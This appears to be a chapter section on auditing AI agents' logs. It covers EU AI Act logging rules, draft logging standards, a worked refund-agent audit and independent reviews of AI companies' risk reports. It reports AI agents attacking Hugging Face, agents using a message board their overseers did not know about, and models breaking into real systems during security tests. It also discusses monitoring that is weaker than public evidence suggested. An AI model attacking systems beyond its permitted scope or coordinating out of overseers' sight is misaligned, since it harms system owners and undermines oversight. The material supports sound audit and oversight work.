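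OpenAI's own report also omits the prompt the agents received, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR summarises the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified weakness. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't repeat the test under the same conditions, even with another model.

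## Rules, access and privacy in an audit

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI set the terms. In the European Union, the AI Act will require some companies to keep logs and show them to the authorities. The Act largely leaves open what those logs must contain, so an auditor still has to work out what a particular log can prove.

### What the EU AI Act requires

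The Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group, but an agent that decides which customers may buy on credit would probably be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page contains the central rule. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

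- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, the company that put the system on the market, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

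Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one high-risk use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from camera images. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't prescribe a file format, protection against later changes, or a record of why the system acted as it did. The provider of a credit agent could log each decision with its time and any errors, omit the memory entries behind it, and argue that the log covers the relevant events. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but Article 12 doesn't require logs to contain the information needed for that explanation.

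It makes sense not to fix a list of events to log, because a medical scanner and a hiring tool produce very different ones. Technical standards were supposed to supply the details, but they are late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites that delay and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules. This amendment of 8 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for Annex I systems will apply from 2 August 2028.

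Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems already on the market by December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells the first unit on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without adding logging. Providers of AI agents may benefit less because they often replace the underlying AI model, and a significant change in design ends the exemption.

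### Standards that are still drafts

The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. Once the EU recognises prEN 18229-1, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 appears to be final yet. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The British edition of prEN 18229-1, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft for comment dated 28 May. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project in November, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed the international text as a final draft in December.

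VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, routine operation, automated checks and human interventions all trigger logging. Entries contain times, component identifiers, error details, retries and escalations. An annex gives a sample data structure, but the draft sets no fixed schema. The listed fields are well suited to diagnosing faults, but an agent may pay a fraudulent refund without any error. VDE's summary doesn't mention a field for the origin of each passage in the prompt. Removing that field did the most damage in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment.

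*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal written specifically for agents, is more detailed. Each record identifies the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and includes a hash of the previous record. Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and lets anyone submit drafts. The IETF's status page for the March version lists it as an individual draft, with no sign of consensus behind it. The August version expires on 19 February 2027.

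The most useful addition in August requires the software to record the decision to allow a payment before a high-risk system makes it, and to add a second record with the result afterwards. If the software wrote only one record after the payment, an auditor couldn't tell whether the check came first. But the software itself labels a record as "pre_execution", and it could do so falsely. An outside timestamp on the first record, combined with the bank's time for the payment, would be much better evidence of the order.

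Sharif also recommends that a gateway or other separate component write the records. This protects them from the agent, but not from a shop that runs the gateway. In AGTP-LOG, another IETF draft (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them, though a shop that owns the platform still could. Another IETF draft proposes linking each action to the original intent, any delegation and the authorisation, which would improve the weak records of exchanges between agents.

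Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to the law. It wrongly says that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards and that ISO/IEC 24970 is a standard for the life cycle of AI systems. It also gives August 2026 as the date when the logging rules take effect, although the EU had postponed them a month before the draft's latest version.

### An audit from claim to report

The first step in an audit is to define the claim to be tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. "Our agent handles refunds safely" is too vague to test. "In October, the agent paid no refund above 200 euros without a manager's approval on the approval page" is specific enough once the auditor has decided whether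 five refunds of 180 euros to one customer count as a single refund.

Next, the auditor maps which events the shop logs, who writes each entry, and how long it lasts:

| Event | Who writes the entry | Independent record | Shop deletes it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An e-mail arrives | Mail gateway | Sender's copy | 90 days |
| The agent stores or reads a memory | Harness | None | 12 months |
| The filter decides | Filter software | None | 30 days |
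| A manager approves | Approval page | None | 12 months |
| The shop pays | Harness | Bank | 12 months |

The map affects how the auditor tests the claim. The bank's list of payments is the best place to start because the shop can't shorten it. The auditor can then look for an approval for each payment, whereas starting from the approvals would miss the payments that have none.

The map also shows that some evidence will soon be deleted. If the audit starts on 20 November, the filter entries for the first 20 days of October are already gone, and the rest of October's will be gone by the end of November. On the first day, the auditor should ask the shop to stop deleting records, even if the map is incomplete. The request should also cover the memory files, the versions of the harness and filter, and any raw reasoning text that the model provider still holds. If the audit will include re-runs,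 the provider must also keep the model available.

The auditor tests the log by planting events whose details are known in advance. For instance, the auditor could create 60 refunds for test accounts and have someone approve them. Some should be awkward cases, such as a payment tool that times out, a run that crashes just after paying, or a reply with two tool calls. Testing a reply with two tool calls would have revealed that SWE-agent doesn't log the replies it rejects. The people who run the log shouldn't know which refunds are tests, and the auditor needs to keep a separate list of the tests so that nobody later counts them as real.

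If all 60 appear correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log loses fewer than 5% of such events. Whether that is good enough depends on how many approvals are missing. Suppose the bank lists 1,240 real refunds above 200 euros in October, and software finds an approval for 1,205 of them. Of the other 35, 12 fall within two hours when the approval page's log was down, so the auditor can't tell whether managers approved them. The remaining 23 look like violations. But a log that loses 5% of approvals would lose about 60 of them, so managers could still have approved all 23. The auditor has to ask the managers about them or plant more events. It would take at least 160 or so planted events, with none lost, to show that missing entries alone probably can't explain the 23.

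Software can compare all 1,240 payments in this case. Questions that require someone to read transcripts, such as whether the agent misled customers, need a random sample. Re-runs come last and are needed only for claims about causes, so the claim about approvals doesn't need them.

The final report should give a verdict on each claim and list the gaps that affect it. Here, managers may have failed to approve as many as 35 refunds (2.8%), but the auditor can't yet say whether the true number is above zero. A report that said only "97.2% compliant" would leave out the missing two hours and the uncertainty about lost entries. The final report should also list what the shop deleted before the audit and what it refused to show.

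### Who may see what

Article 21 of the AI Act lets an authority obtain a high-risk system's logs from the provider by making a reasoned request. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must send their requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The European Union's amendment doesn't affect any power these bodies have under other laws to ask companies directly. Orrick notes that the amendment also clarifies the European AI Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. The Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to the logs, so they depend on agreements with the companies.

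METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much such agreements can differ. For the March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to over two dozen questions. For the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it, but it did neither.

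Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, even though the public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a detailed appendix on monitoring with a section on its limitations.

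Even the reviewers read only Anthropic's account of its monitoring, not the underlying logs. Anthropic could also veto reviews. If companies can stop unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set, and readers can't tell how many are missing. Here a critical review did appear, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to block criticism.

The terms have since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may remove material such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section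 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Every audit agreement should include that right, because it reveals no company secrets and lets readers know how much they can't check.

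Preparing transcripts for outside reviewers can also reveal gaps before the reviewers have read anything. In July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but it depends on the first stage having correctly set aside 98% of the transcripts.

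The fourth incident also shows that six months can be too short. If Anthropic had kept its January transcripts for exactly six months, they would have been gone by August.

### Privacy as a cost of logging

Privacy is a reason to keep less data and delete it sooner, which conflicts with the earlier points in this section. A customer service agent's transcripts contain names, addresses, orders and complaints, and its memory may contain facts about people who have never used it. Each stored copy can leak, and everyone who reads a transcript learns things about customers that they may not need to know. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process only the personal data they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to delete the data once the purpose no longer requires it.

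The shop could replace names with codes in the copy that reviewers read, and keep amounts and approvals for longer than the text of e-mails. Sharif is much stricter, allowing only hashes of inputs, outputs and tool parameters in the log and keeping any raw text in a separate store with its own access controls. An auditor with access to both can hash a stored e-mail and compare the result with the log to confirm that it is the one the agent received. Without the raw text, the log shows that the agent called the payment tool, but not that it paid 900 euros.

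Hashes also protect privacy less than Sharif's draft claims. Someone can recover short content from its hash by guessing, although the draft states that nobody can. Suppose a hash covers only an order number and an amount. With 10,000 possible order numbers and 100,000 possible amounts, there are a billion combinations, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret.

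Deletion is harder. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, among others. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, and an append-only log is designed to make removal impossible. There are several ways around this:

| Method | What remains after deletion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the entry with a "tombstone" | Its identifier, time and original hash, and a reason for the deletion | An operator can pass off the removal of evidence as a privacy request |
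| Encrypt each entry with its own key, then destroy the key | Unreadable content, with the chain intact | The deletion fails if a copy of the key survives |
| Keep the content outside the log | A hash of the content, with the chain intact | Someone may guess short content |

With any of these methods, the log can keep a hash of the full original content as a fingerprint. If the shop deletes an e-mail and the sender still has a copy, an auditor can use the fingerprint to check that the copy matches the deleted e-mail. An auditor should also count the tombstones and ask for the request that led to each one.

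Source labels help with deletion as well as auditing. If the shop has to delete e-mail e1, the label on memory m7 shows that the memory repeats part of the e-mail and may need to be deleted too.

Courts can require a company to keep data that it has promised to delete. In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, the court ended the duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September, but the logs already saved remained available for the case.

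The dispute then moved to who could read the conversations. The court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search this sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026. The full sample is better evidence for an auditor, who can't work out from search results alone how often ChatGPT reproduces an article. But the order reduced the privacy of users who had no part in the lawsuit, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. A company that wants to keep a promise to delete data has to limit what it records, which also limits what an auditor can find out later.

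### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that calls for transparency rest on two doubtful assumptions, that seeing inside a system leads to understanding it and that understanding it makes it possible to hold someone accountable. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. A company can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. People often understand a system only by working with it and changing it, and the system may have changed by the time they read about it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, institutions and software together instead of looking only inside the program.

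The Hugging Face incident supports much of this. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board weeks before the attack, but the people responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered, and more detailed logs wouldn't have fixed that.

A record can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone understand the system, because it lets people check specific claims. METR didn't need to know how OpenAI's model worked to discover that the first set of transcripts left out most of the attack. Anthropic corrected its count of incidents from three to four because it still had the transcripts.

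This reply works only for claims precise enough to be proved false, and it doesn't answer the objection about power. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't make a company change anything. Under the AI Act, European authorities that read these logs will be able to order a provider to correct a high-risk system or withdraw it from the market from December 2027. Whether they can use that power will often depend on log fields that Article 12 leaves to the provider's discretion.
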